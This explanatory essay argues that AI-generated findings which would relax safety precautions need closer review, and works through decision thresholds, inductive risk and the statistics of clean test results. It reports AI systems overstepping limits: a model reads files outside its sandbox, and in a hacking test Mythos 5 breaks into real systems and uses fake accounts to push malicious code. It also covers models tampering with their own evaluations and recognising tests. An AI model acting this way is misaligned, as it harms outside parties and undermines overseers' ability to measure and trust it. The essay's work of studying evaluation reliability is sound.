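# Extra scrutiny for AI-generated results that would relax safety precautions

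## What is a finding that relaxes precautions, and how do AI systems come to produce one?

AI developers test each new model before release, and the results help them decide which safeguards it needs. AI systems now do a growing share of this work. They repair the test software, grade transcripts and comment on drafts of the safety report. Some of the resulting findings, if people accept them, justify removing a safeguard or never adding it. One proposal is for people to check such findings more closely than findings that call for more safeguards.

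### The basic terms

A precaution, or safeguard, is any measure kept in place to lower a risk, such as a filter, a test, an access limit or a delay. A relaxing finding is a result that would justify removing, weakening or not adopting a precaution. A tightening finding would justify adding or strengthening one.

Suppose a town tests its bathing lake for bacteria and closes the beach when the count is high. A clean sample is a relaxing finding, because it gives the town a reason to reopen the beach or keep it open. A sample with a high count is a tightening finding. Either can be wrong. Someone may have taken the clean sample from the wrong end of the lake, in which case swimmers could fall ill. A high count may come from a dirty bottle at the lab, and the town would then close the beach unnecessarily.

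Now suppose the courier drops the bottle, so there is no result. Whether the beach opens then depends on who has the burden of proof, meaning which side must produce the evidence and so loses if the evidence is unclear. This is separate from the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be before the town accepts it, such as one clean sample or clean samples three days in a row. A town could put the burden on whoever wants to open the beach and still accept one hasty sample.

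Unclear results come up in AI testing too, and a developer can treat them differently from one test to the next. One example is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document on testing that the company published in September 2026 alongside Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These are a single model, called Fable with strict filters and Mythos with looser ones. Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether the model would significantly help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it treated the model as though it would and applied filters and access controls to match. In a test of covert influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk. Anthropic classed that result as inconclusive, because the test seemed to have hit its ceiling and its targets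 were simulated people. Both calls may well have been right, but Anthropic kept precautions in place because of uncertainty in the first case and gave less weight to a finding that favored tighter precautions because of uncertainty in the second.

Findings about AI that relax precautions mostly take one of three forms. The broadest is that a model is safe. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 showed "no new concerning alignment properties" and rated its alignment risk, roughly the risk that the model acts on goals its makers did not intend, as "very low". A narrower form is that a particular risk is absent. For example, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not substitute for the rare experts a team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 similarly reports no indication that the model can develop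 novel offensive cyber capabilities and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards).

The remaining form is a finding that a safeguard is unnecessary or stricter than it has to be. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it tuned the filters conservatively, knowing that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. For Fable 5.1, the company adjusted the filters to catch fewer harmless requests and let users at every access level use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Evidence that a filter mostly blocks harmless requests is also a finding that relaxes precautions, and it may be correct.

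Findings that tighten precautions are easier to notice than findings that relax them. In April 2026, Anthropic saw such a large jump in the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview that it decided against general release and gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Relaxing findings often lead to no visible change, because many of them are only reasons not to add stronger precautions. A developer can also choose not to act on a relaxing finding. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its capability threshold for novel weapons, the level of dangerous ability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards, but it still applied the expanded biology restrictions it had chosen for Mythos 5.

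### Who does the testing

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes the steps from first test to release decision. Specialist teams first test the capabilities of versions from several points in the model's training, including some without safety training, and their final assessment considers the scores of every version. Software runs and scores many of these tests. Outside experts also test the model by hand, and trials measure how much it helps people with difficult biology.

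A behavioural audit tests what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it could do. The developer runs the model through many simulated situations and looks for behaviour such as lying, cheating and helping with misuse. This produces too many transcripts for people to read them all. The assessment of Mythos 5.1 generated tens of thousands and relied on extensive model-assisted review, while Anthropic's experts read hundreds by hand. If those hundreds came from the same pool, people read roughly one transcript in a hundred.

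Models also help to estimate how far anyone should trust the audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method used for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states goes through each audit transcript, and a judge model scores the transcript for test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's sense of being in a test to a concrete choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. This figure matters a good deal because a model that knows it is in a test may behave better than usual, but the figure itself depends on a model's grading.

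In February a separate group inside Anthropic, the Alignment Stress Testing team, criticised the capability report. The report and the criticism both went to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive, who made the decision. People still make such decisions, sometimes on impressions. Opus 4.6's benchmark scores were roughly high enough that Anthropic could no longer easily use them to rule out that the model had reached its threshold for automated AI research. The company relied instead on qualitative judgement and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully automate an entry-level remote research or engineering job there. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) called marginal risk assessments of this sort "a function of vibes", but granted that most of the decisions turn out well.

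### A model that helped to test itself

In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic also disclosed that its staff had used the model extensively, through the company's programming tool Claude Code, "to debug its own evaluation infrastructure", the software that runs the tests. Under time pressure, they had also used it to analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could tamper with the instruments that measure it. Suppose a fault in the software cuts a test short, so that the model scores low on a dangerous ability. The score would look like a finding that relaxes precautions, and a model assigned to debug the software could leave the fault in place.

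Anthropic thought this risk was small for Opus 4.6. It believes its current training practices are unlikely to produce models with dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. But that lack of evidence is itself a finding that relaxes precautions, and it came from the same round of testing that the model had been helping with. The argument is therefore partly circular, though the belief about training practices does not depend on that testing. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 also claimed that the model was unable to undermine its own alignment assessment, in part because it was not reliable enough at complex tasks, a reason that weakens as models improve.

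A test can also go wrong through an honest mistake. Anthropic warned of this risk, saying that as models improve and schedules stay tight, "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but thought the process behind it "is breaking down".

Later in 2026 Anthropic also used a model at the end of the process, to review its risk assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its August assessment of how much risk its models pose, makes its case on misalignment in eight numbered claims, most of them reassuring, such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". The same chapter includes a review by Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the reviewer was an instance of Mythos 5 with access to internal chat channels, documents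 and code. The review took 24 minutes and began by stating the reviewer's own conflict of interest.

The September system card includes another such review, which Anthropic labelled experimental. Mythos 5 compared a near-final draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions. It called the draft "an accurate and unusually candid summary" but pointed out two omissions. The draft described only one incident, in which the model had read files outside its sandbox (the sealed-off environment for a test), although staff had grouped it with two similar observations. The list of the audit's blind spots also left out some gaps that staff had identified. Anthropic replied that it needed third parties' approval to describe the two observations, and that neither was as concerning as the incident in the card.

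The review found real omissions, and Anthropic published them. But "this assessment is fair" is a relaxing finding about the testing, since anyone who accepts it has less reason to look further. Here, that finding came from an earlier model made by the same company. By Anthropic's own account, an outside partner had caught the sandbox incident after the company's internal evaluations missed it.

### The proposal

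Two findings can rest on equally good evidence and the same amount of AI work, yet one would loosen a precaution and the other would tighten it. Under the proposal, qualified people review the relaxing finding more closely before anyone acts on it. The proposal doesn't specify how much more closely, or who the reviewers should be. A developer could place the burden of proof on the relaxing finding, so that the precaution stays if the review is inconclusive. It could also raise the standard of proof, for example by requiring someone to repeat the test or check the raw transcripts. Precautions can still be relaxed, and findings that would tighten them still get ordinary review.

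Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, contains something close to this. One row of its main table concerns AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams. Anthropic writes that such systems might do much of the research behind risk assessment and might be very good at deception, in which case "analyses of threats from AIs should follow very high evidentiary standards". Developers should also consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence. Because Anthropic asks the developer to make a strong argument for safety, whoever argues for relaxing precautions has the burden of proof and must meet the high standard.

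The passage commits Anthropic to only limited action. It is one of several recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot promise to follow alone. The row applies only from a threshold that Anthropic says its models have not crossed, though Mowshowitz disputes this for Mythos 5.2. The stated concern is also limited to manipulation and does not cover ordinary error. But AI can do much of the analysis before models reach the threshold, and Opus 4.6 was already analysing evaluation results in February.

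Close human review can show that a finding that relaxes precautions is inadequately supported. In May METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates the most capable models, published a review of Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was "very low". In their original review, the reviewers, who had access to non-public material, found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion, which is different from finding that the risk was high.

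### Less time to check

Reviews like that take time, and outside testers have been getting less of it. Some had only days with a new model where they used to have weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026. Researchers often shared a single connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage caps. Costs were also rising. One tester wanted to build a harder cybersecurity test around unpublished software flaws, and information on a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with developers because developers grant access voluntarily. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests.

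METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1. It ran a few tests and otherwise relied mainly on background knowledge and on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR (2026) thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. That finding relaxes precautions against a very large risk, and METR reached it with access to the model and some information from the company. METR referred readers to a later assessment, for which it had seen much more of Anthropic's internal information.

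When experts at the companies have time to read only hundreds of transcripts out of tens of thousands, they have to choose what to check. Under the proposal, they would start with the findings that someone intends to use to justify loosening a precaution, which would leave them less time to catch false alarms.

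## Why should the cost of being wrong set how much evidence is needed?

Reviewers who focus on results that would relax precautions will miss some false alarms. This focus is worthwhile only if a missed danger does much more harm than a needless precaution. A developer can use simple arithmetic to work out how sure it should be before it drops a precaution.

### The threshold

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to remove a filter from a model. Write H for the harm that follows if the danger is real and the filter is gone. Write C for the cost of keeping the filter, which the developer and its users pay whether or not the danger is real: blocked requests, slower work, staff time. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Removing the filter has an expected cost of p × H, and keeping it costs C. The developer should therefore remove it only if p × H is less than C, which is the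 same as

p < C/H

Before removing the filter, the developer should be more than 99.9% sure that the danger is absent if the harm would be a thousand times the filter's cost, but being more than 80% sure is enough if the harm would be only five times the cost.

Weather forecasters know this rule well. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) applies it to choices such as whether a governor should evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane. The governor should act when the forecast probability exceeds the cost of the evacuation divided by the loss it would prevent. If the evacuation costs a tenth of that loss, the governor should act on any chance above 10%, and waiting until the hurricane is more likely than not will often be too late.

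*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the classic medical version of this rule, which is to treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + benefit/harm). The benefit is what treatment does for a patient who has the disease, and the harm is what it does to one who doesn't. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. For the filter, the benefit is H − C and the harm is C, so the formula reduces to C/H.

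Djulbegovic and colleagues add two refinements that also apply to AI. First, a less effective treatment has a higher threshold. Similarly, a filter that prevents only half the harm has a threshold of 2C/H. Second, the threshold rises with the weight a patient gives to side effects, so two patients who agree on every medical fact can rationally choose differently. A developer and the public could likewise disagree about a filter, particularly if the developer bears most of C and the public bears most of H.

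### A worked example

In this invented example, C/H is 0.1% for a precaution against a danger that 200 of every 10,000 models like this one (2%) pose. A fairly good test for that danger flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones.

| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance of danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag | 180 | 980 | 15.5% |
| Clear | 20 | 8,820 | 0.23% |

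A clear result cuts the chance of danger from 2% to 0.23%, which is still more than twice the 0.1% threshold, so the developer should keep the precaution. A flag raises the chance to 15.5%, which is ample reason for caution even though most flags (980 out of 1,160) are false. Caution was justified without a flag, since 2% is already twenty times the threshold.

Suppose a reviewer then checks the models that the test cleared, catches 80% of the dangerous ones, and never objects to a safe one. Four dangerous models remain among 8,824, or 0.05%, so the developer can relax the precaution. A reviewer who tends to miss the same dangers as the test might catch only 30%. Then 14 dangerous models remain, or 0.16%, and the precaution should stay. To get below the threshold, the reviewer has to catch at least 12 of the 20 dangerous models that the test missed. A second check therefore helps only to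 the extent that it catches what the first one misses, and when AI models do both checks, they may miss the same dangers.

Reviewing the flags achieves much less at these stakes. Even if an excellent reviewer correctly clears all 980 safe models that the test flagged and mistakenly clears only one dangerous model, the chance that a cleared model is dangerous is 1 in 981, still just over 0.1%. The best argument for the proposal from the arithmetic is that a competent second look at a clear result will usually change what the developer should do, while a second look at a flag almost never will.

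Which results need review depends heavily on C/H, though. If the precaution were ten times as costly, C/H would be 1%, and the 0.23% chance of danger left after a clear result would be low enough for the developer to relax without any review. If C/H is 5%, a 2% chance of danger no longer justifies the precaution, so the developer starts without it and a clear result changes nothing. A flag would now justify adding the precaution, and because most flags are false, flags need a second look. If C/H is 20%, even a flag doesn't justify the precaution until a reviewer has thrown out more than a quarter of the false ones.

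The case for extra scrutiny of findings that would relax precautions thus rests on the stakes, which depend largely on whether anyone can undo the mistake. A developer that keeps a needless filter for another month can remove it next month, having incurred a month's worth of C, but one that publishes the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make it work) cannot take them back. C/H is tiny when the harm is permanent and the precaution is a minor, temporary burden. It can be large when the precaution blocks valuable work for years or causes harm of its own.

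The starting estimate of 2% matters just as much. If it had been 0.5%, a clear result would have left a 0.06% chance of danger, low enough to relax precautions without review even at the strictest of these thresholds. If it had been 10%, a clear result would have left a 1.2% chance, too high even for a threshold of 1%. People who disagree about a finding that would relax precautions may agree about the test and the costs, and differ only in how likely they thought the danger was beforehand.

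### Whose job is it to weigh the mistake?

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, and since the middle of the last century they have debated whether scientists should consider its consequences. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid doing so. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. Anyone would want more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction before they detonated it, and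 whether they had consciously asked themselves that question.

One answer is that scientists should report the probability that a hypothesis is true and let other people decide how to act on it. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) is the classic defence of this view. Suppose tests on a sample make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a physician who wants to inoculate children. A scientist who only accepts or rejects the batch will serve one of them badly. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for every less serious use. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the vet and the physician can each apply the threshold that fits their decision.

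AI testing has the same problem. A finding that a model gives little help with dangerous biology might inform both whether to let vetted researchers use it without a filter and whether to publish its weights. C/H is much lower for the second decision, because publication is irreversible. If testers report a probability instead of the verdict "safe", the people making each decision can take that difference into account.

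Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that accepting it requires the same kind of value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, but he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how probable a body of evidence makes a hypothesis, and that physics books list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. He thought such difficulties might be fatal to his view, but that they still wouldn't justify the idea that scientists accept hypotheses.

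Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, raised a more practical problem. By the time a probability reaches the person who decides, researchers have already made choices that affect which errors are likely. One is the significance level, which trades false positives against false negatives. A less visible one is how to classify what appears on a microscope slide. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats dosed with dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and regulators came to rely on it. Pathologists read the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. They counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides. The seven pathologists of 1990 could not agree on how to classify what they saw, so they voted, and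 counted four out of seven as a consensus.

A pathologist can make dioxin look safer than it is by calling every borderline slide harmless, or more dangerous by calling them all cancerous. Either policy may be defensible, but the choice can affect regulation. The state of Maine relaxed its dioxin rule after the 1990 reading. Hiding the doses from the pathologists could not fully solve the problem, because they recognised other damage in the livers of the heavily dosed rats. Assumptions about whether dioxin has a safe dose matter even more than how the slides are read. According to Douglas, countries that assumed a safe dose exists allowed about a hundred times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the US.

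All of this can happen without anyone being dishonest, and an official who receives only the final number can't notice it. The same is true of the 43% figure for test awareness in Mythos 5.2's audit. A judge model that treated ambiguous transcripts differently would have produced a different percentage, before any executive asked whether the audit was good enough.

Douglas argues that values can help settle how much evidence a claim needs but are never evidence for the claim, so wanting something to be true is still a bad reason to believe it. Philosophers still disagree about how far the point extends. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, then repairs it for scientists who advise governments. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that recent criticisms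 defeat some versions of the argument but hold that no formal method can settle the trade-offs behind it.

Jeffrey seems right that whoever reports a finding should give a probability instead of a verdict, but Douglas also seems right that the probability isn't enough. A decision-maker also needs to know which borderline calls went into it, and how much the probability would change if those calls had been made differently.

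### More evidence, or a stricter threshold?

A reviewer can be strict about a finding that would relax precautions by asking for more evidence or by demanding a lower probability of danger on the existing evidence. On Jeffrey's view, the stakes should affect the threshold and leave the probability estimate unchanged, so the 0.23% in the example stays the same whatever the stakes. A reviewer who reports it as 1% because a mistake would be terrible has counted the stakes twice, since C/H already includes them. The inflated figure will also mislead anyone who uses it for a different decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a proposal to adjust probabilities in roughly this way, by giving evidence of serious harm more weight than evidence of safety, and records the objection that this would distort people's beliefs over time.

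More evidence is worth having when it could change the decision. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) made this precise for doctors in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* by deriving two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold and treats without further testing if it is above the upper one. The test is worth its risks only when the probability is between the two.

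The example shows what a review could be worth. Let C be 1 unit and H be 1,000, and consider the 8,840 models with clear results. Keeping the precaution on all of them costs 8,840 units. Dropping it from all of them costs 20,000 on average, because 20 are dangerous. With the reviewer who catches 80% of dangerous models, the developer keeps the precaution on 16 models and drops it from the rest, four of which are dangerous, for a total cost of 4,016. The review therefore saves 4,824 units, a little over half of C per model, and is worth commissioning if it costs less than that. With the reviewer who catches 30%, dropping the precaution from the models that pass would cost about 14,000 units, more than keeping it on all of them, so the developer should keep it and skip the review.

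Even when C/H is 1% and the clear result is enough, the better reviewer would save about a fifth of C per model, so a review that takes little effort can be worthwhile.

So the decision-maker should set the threshold and ask for more evidence when the estimated risk is above it and a good review could plausibly bring the estimate below it. Sometimes no affordable evidence will do that, and the developer must either keep incurring C or accept a risk above its own threshold. Douglas cites a cost of roughly $3 million for a single two-year cancer study on 200 rats, and using more animals would cost more.

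### When nobody knows the probability

All of this requires a value for p, and for a new kind of danger, nobody may have a defensible one. The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to say what to do in that case. The version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The 1998 Wingspread statement, by a group that included scientists, lawyers and environmentalists, is stronger. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and places the burden of proof on those who want to carry it out.

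*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) accepts weak versions of the principle but argues against a strong one, which demands regulation of any possible threat to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some possible risk, so the strong principle forbids them all. For example, a filter on biology questions might stop a terrorist, but it might also delay a vaccine. Sunstein argues that people find guidance in the strong principle only because they overlook some of the risks. He would instead match the response to the evidence, with more research when the evidence of harm is weak, public disclosure when it is somewhat stronger, and controls when it is stronger still.

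The objection succeeds against the principle as he states it, but few of the principle's defenders hold that version. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the strong principle as a rule about who has the burden of proof on safety. Under this rule, a firm must show that its product is safe enough before it can proceed, so it has a reason to study the risks. If it could proceed until someone else proved harm, it would have a reason not to study them. Most formulations also apply only to severe threats, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal.

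The most defensible version of the precautionary principle comes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. It starts from maximin, a decision rule that selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general policy, maximin is far too cautious. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option even if the second is 99% likely to yield 15. Jeffrey had called a close relative of the rule "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", though he allowed that it sometimes seems right and regretted that nobody could say when. Fifty years later Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, proposed using maximin when four conditions hold: nobody has reliable probabilities, the people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, the other options could end in an unacceptable outcome,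 and the threat is realistic.

The philosopher Daniel Steel adds two requirements that directly address Sunstein's objection. First, the principle must not recommend a precaution that it would also forbid because of that precaution's own risks. Second, people should choose the cheapest precaution that passes this test.

For a filter against help with biological weapons, three of Gardiner's conditions are fairly easy to meet, but the one about gains is harder. It plausibly holds for a filter that rarely blocks anything useful, but is much less plausible for a restriction that stops defenders from finding software flaws before attackers do. Where it fails, the developer has to return to the C/H threshold and use a rough range for p, which is often enough. If the credible estimates run from 0.2% to 5% and the threshold is 0.1%, the precaution should stay, and nobody needs to settle on a single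 number. If they run from 0.05% to 2%, the range includes the threshold, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

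## Why is it harder to show that a danger is absent than that it is present?

Estimates of how likely a danger is come largely from tests. A test that finds the danger can immediately raise the lowest plausible estimate, but a test that finds nothing usually lowers the highest plausible estimate only a little.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious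 code. This shows that Mythos 5 can do such a thing, and no further prompts are needed to establish it.

The claim "Mythos 5 cannot do this" would have applied to every prompt, tool and user the model could encounter, including combinations nobody has thought of. No set of tests covers them all. Developers can make a weaker claim, such as that the model does this very rarely, and use statistics to work out how much testing it needs.

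### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

A model that fails 1% of the time will pass 300 trials in a row about one time in twenty, so 300 clean trials don't rule out a 1% failure rate. By the same standard, if all 43 of AISI's runs had been clean, it could have ruled out only failure rates above about 7%.

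A failure rate of 1% is very high for a widely used model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. At one failure per million queries, a billion queries would produce a thousand failures. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

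Even these figures are optimistic, because test prompts are often paraphrases of one another. If 300 prompts form families of 25 paraphrases, and answers within a family are only slightly correlated (0.1), the prompts carry about as much information as 88 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 1% to about 3.4%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives this correction and also identifies when a clean record is good evidence.

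Suppose a model fails on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, and we want to know which. A clean run on 520 prompts, the size of a popular public test set, is strong evidence for the lower rate. Even a single failure would favour the lower rate, because a model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times. When failures are rarer, a clean run is much weaker evidence than a failure. If the possible rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, a clean run is almost no evidence for the lower rate, while a single failure is about 26 times stronger evidence for the higher one.

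Kaur combines this with the severity of a mistake. A regulator might start from even odds and consider releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as a needless delay. This regulator needs 915 clean prompts to accept that the rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, but about 92,000 when both rates are a hundred times lower. By this reasoning, rare catastrophes require the most evidence, but each clean test provides the least evidence about them.

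### When the test differs from real use

The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble the situations in which people will use the model. If they don't, the 3/n bound applies only to the test. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Ordinary queries are a poor comparison for attacks, though, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to use instead.

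In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to close the gap by having a new model write the next reply in real conversations that users had held with an earlier model, then counting the misbehaviour. Most of their forecasts for the GPT-5 series were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. But one forecast was far too low, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attributed most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They also warned that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

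Testers can learn more from a test with no failures by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet done so, and extrapolated from the riskiest ones. Their forecasts for 90,000 queries, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their misuse cases. But *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that such forecasts can go wrong when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. Developers should worry most about this case when the danger is new.

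### How medicine tests a claim of "no worse"

In 1995 the statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland published a short paper, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", criticizing the habit in medical research of reading "no statistically significant difference" as "no difference". *Replication of null results* explains the mistake in terms of statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size. A study with 80% power misses a real effect of that size one time in five, and a smaller study misses it more often.

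A researcher who wants to find no difference could therefore recruit fewer patients. *Problems in the reporting of acne clinical trials* describes a 60-participant trial whose investigators claimed that two acne treatments were equivalent because they had found no significant difference between them. The investigators had not decided beforehand how small the difference had to be for the treatments to count as equivalent.

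Taken literally, Altman and Bland's title is too strong. A clean result is evidence of absence to the extent that the test would have found the danger if it were there. In the earlier worked example, a clean result cut the chance of danger from 2% to 0.23%. The mistake is to count a clean result as evidence without asking how likely the test was to find the danger.

A non-inferiority trial aims to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one, within a margin set before the trial starts. If the old drug cures 80% of patients, the researchers might accept a cure rate up to 5 percentage points lower because the new drug has fewer side effects. After the trial, they calculate a confidence interval for the difference. If it runs from 8 points worse to 6 points better, there is no significant difference, but the trial has not shown that the new drug is "no worse", because it could be 8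 points worse. If a larger trial narrows the interval to between 3 points worse and 1 point better, the claim succeeds. A small trial therefore makes the claim harder to support, and setting the margin in advance prevents anyone from deciding afterwards that 8 points would have been acceptable.

The margin isn't enough. If half the patients in both groups never took their tablets, the two drugs would look more alike than they are. Such carelessness makes it harder to show a difference in an ordinary trial, but makes a non-inferiority trial more likely to succeed. Researchers running a non-inferiority trial therefore also need evidence that it could have detected a difference, for example from a third group on a placebo that does clearly worse.

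A developer that wants to loosen a filter could follow the same steps. It would state in advance how many more harmful answers it would accept, run enough trials to rule out a larger increase, and show that its test can detect harmful answers.

### Finding a known danger first

Laboratories handle that last requirement with a positive control, a sample known to contain what the test is meant to detect. The lab that checks the bathing lake could add bacteria to a bottle of clean water and see whether its test detects them. If it doesn't, a clean result from the lake is no evidence that the lake is free of those bacteria.

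For an AI test, the positive control can be a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Developers also need to know how often the test flags acceptable models. If a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a clean result cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nine. If it flags 90% of dangerous models but 85% of acceptable ones, a clean result cuts the odds by only a third. With a fixed set of prompts, a clean result would need about 4,400 prompts to cut the odds by a factor of nine if the question were whether the failure rate is one in 1,000 or half that. The same method can show whether human reviewers notice planted errors.

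*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes something close to a positive control. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. In August it found a fourth, in transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a simpler filter had picked out. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

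Finding the four incidents again is somewhat reassuring, but a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so finding them is weak evidence that the scan would catch other kinds of incidents.

### Weak elicitation

The result of testing an AI model depends on how hard the testers try, which isn't a problem for a lab testing lake water. The effort to bring out the most a model can do in a test is called elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites Apollo Research's observation that models that fail when given a bare question and no tools often succeed with a better setup. This matters most in a rule-out evaluation, a test meant to show that a model is below a capability threshold, because a low score may only mean that the testers gave up early.

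A clumsy prompt, a missing tool and a short time limit all lower a model's score, which makes the model look safer than it is. Some faults raise the score, for example if the answers were in the model's training data. But a tester who is short of time is more likely to underestimate a model than to overestimate it.

A model can also score low because it refuses to answer. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on questions about hazardous chemistry. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both got 70–75% right. When the questions were rewritten as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Anyone who saw only o1's refusals could have concluded that it lacked the knowledge, but it had as much as GPT-4o and better safeguards. An attacker who got past those safeguards, or stole the model and removed them, could still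 use that knowledge. Developers therefore test versions without safety training.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating a capability score as a lower bound and leaving a safety margin above it. The right size for that margin is hard to determine because it has to cover prompts and tools that nobody has tried. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (June 2025), tests were generally not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

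### Models that recognise tests

More effort may not help if the model can detect that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

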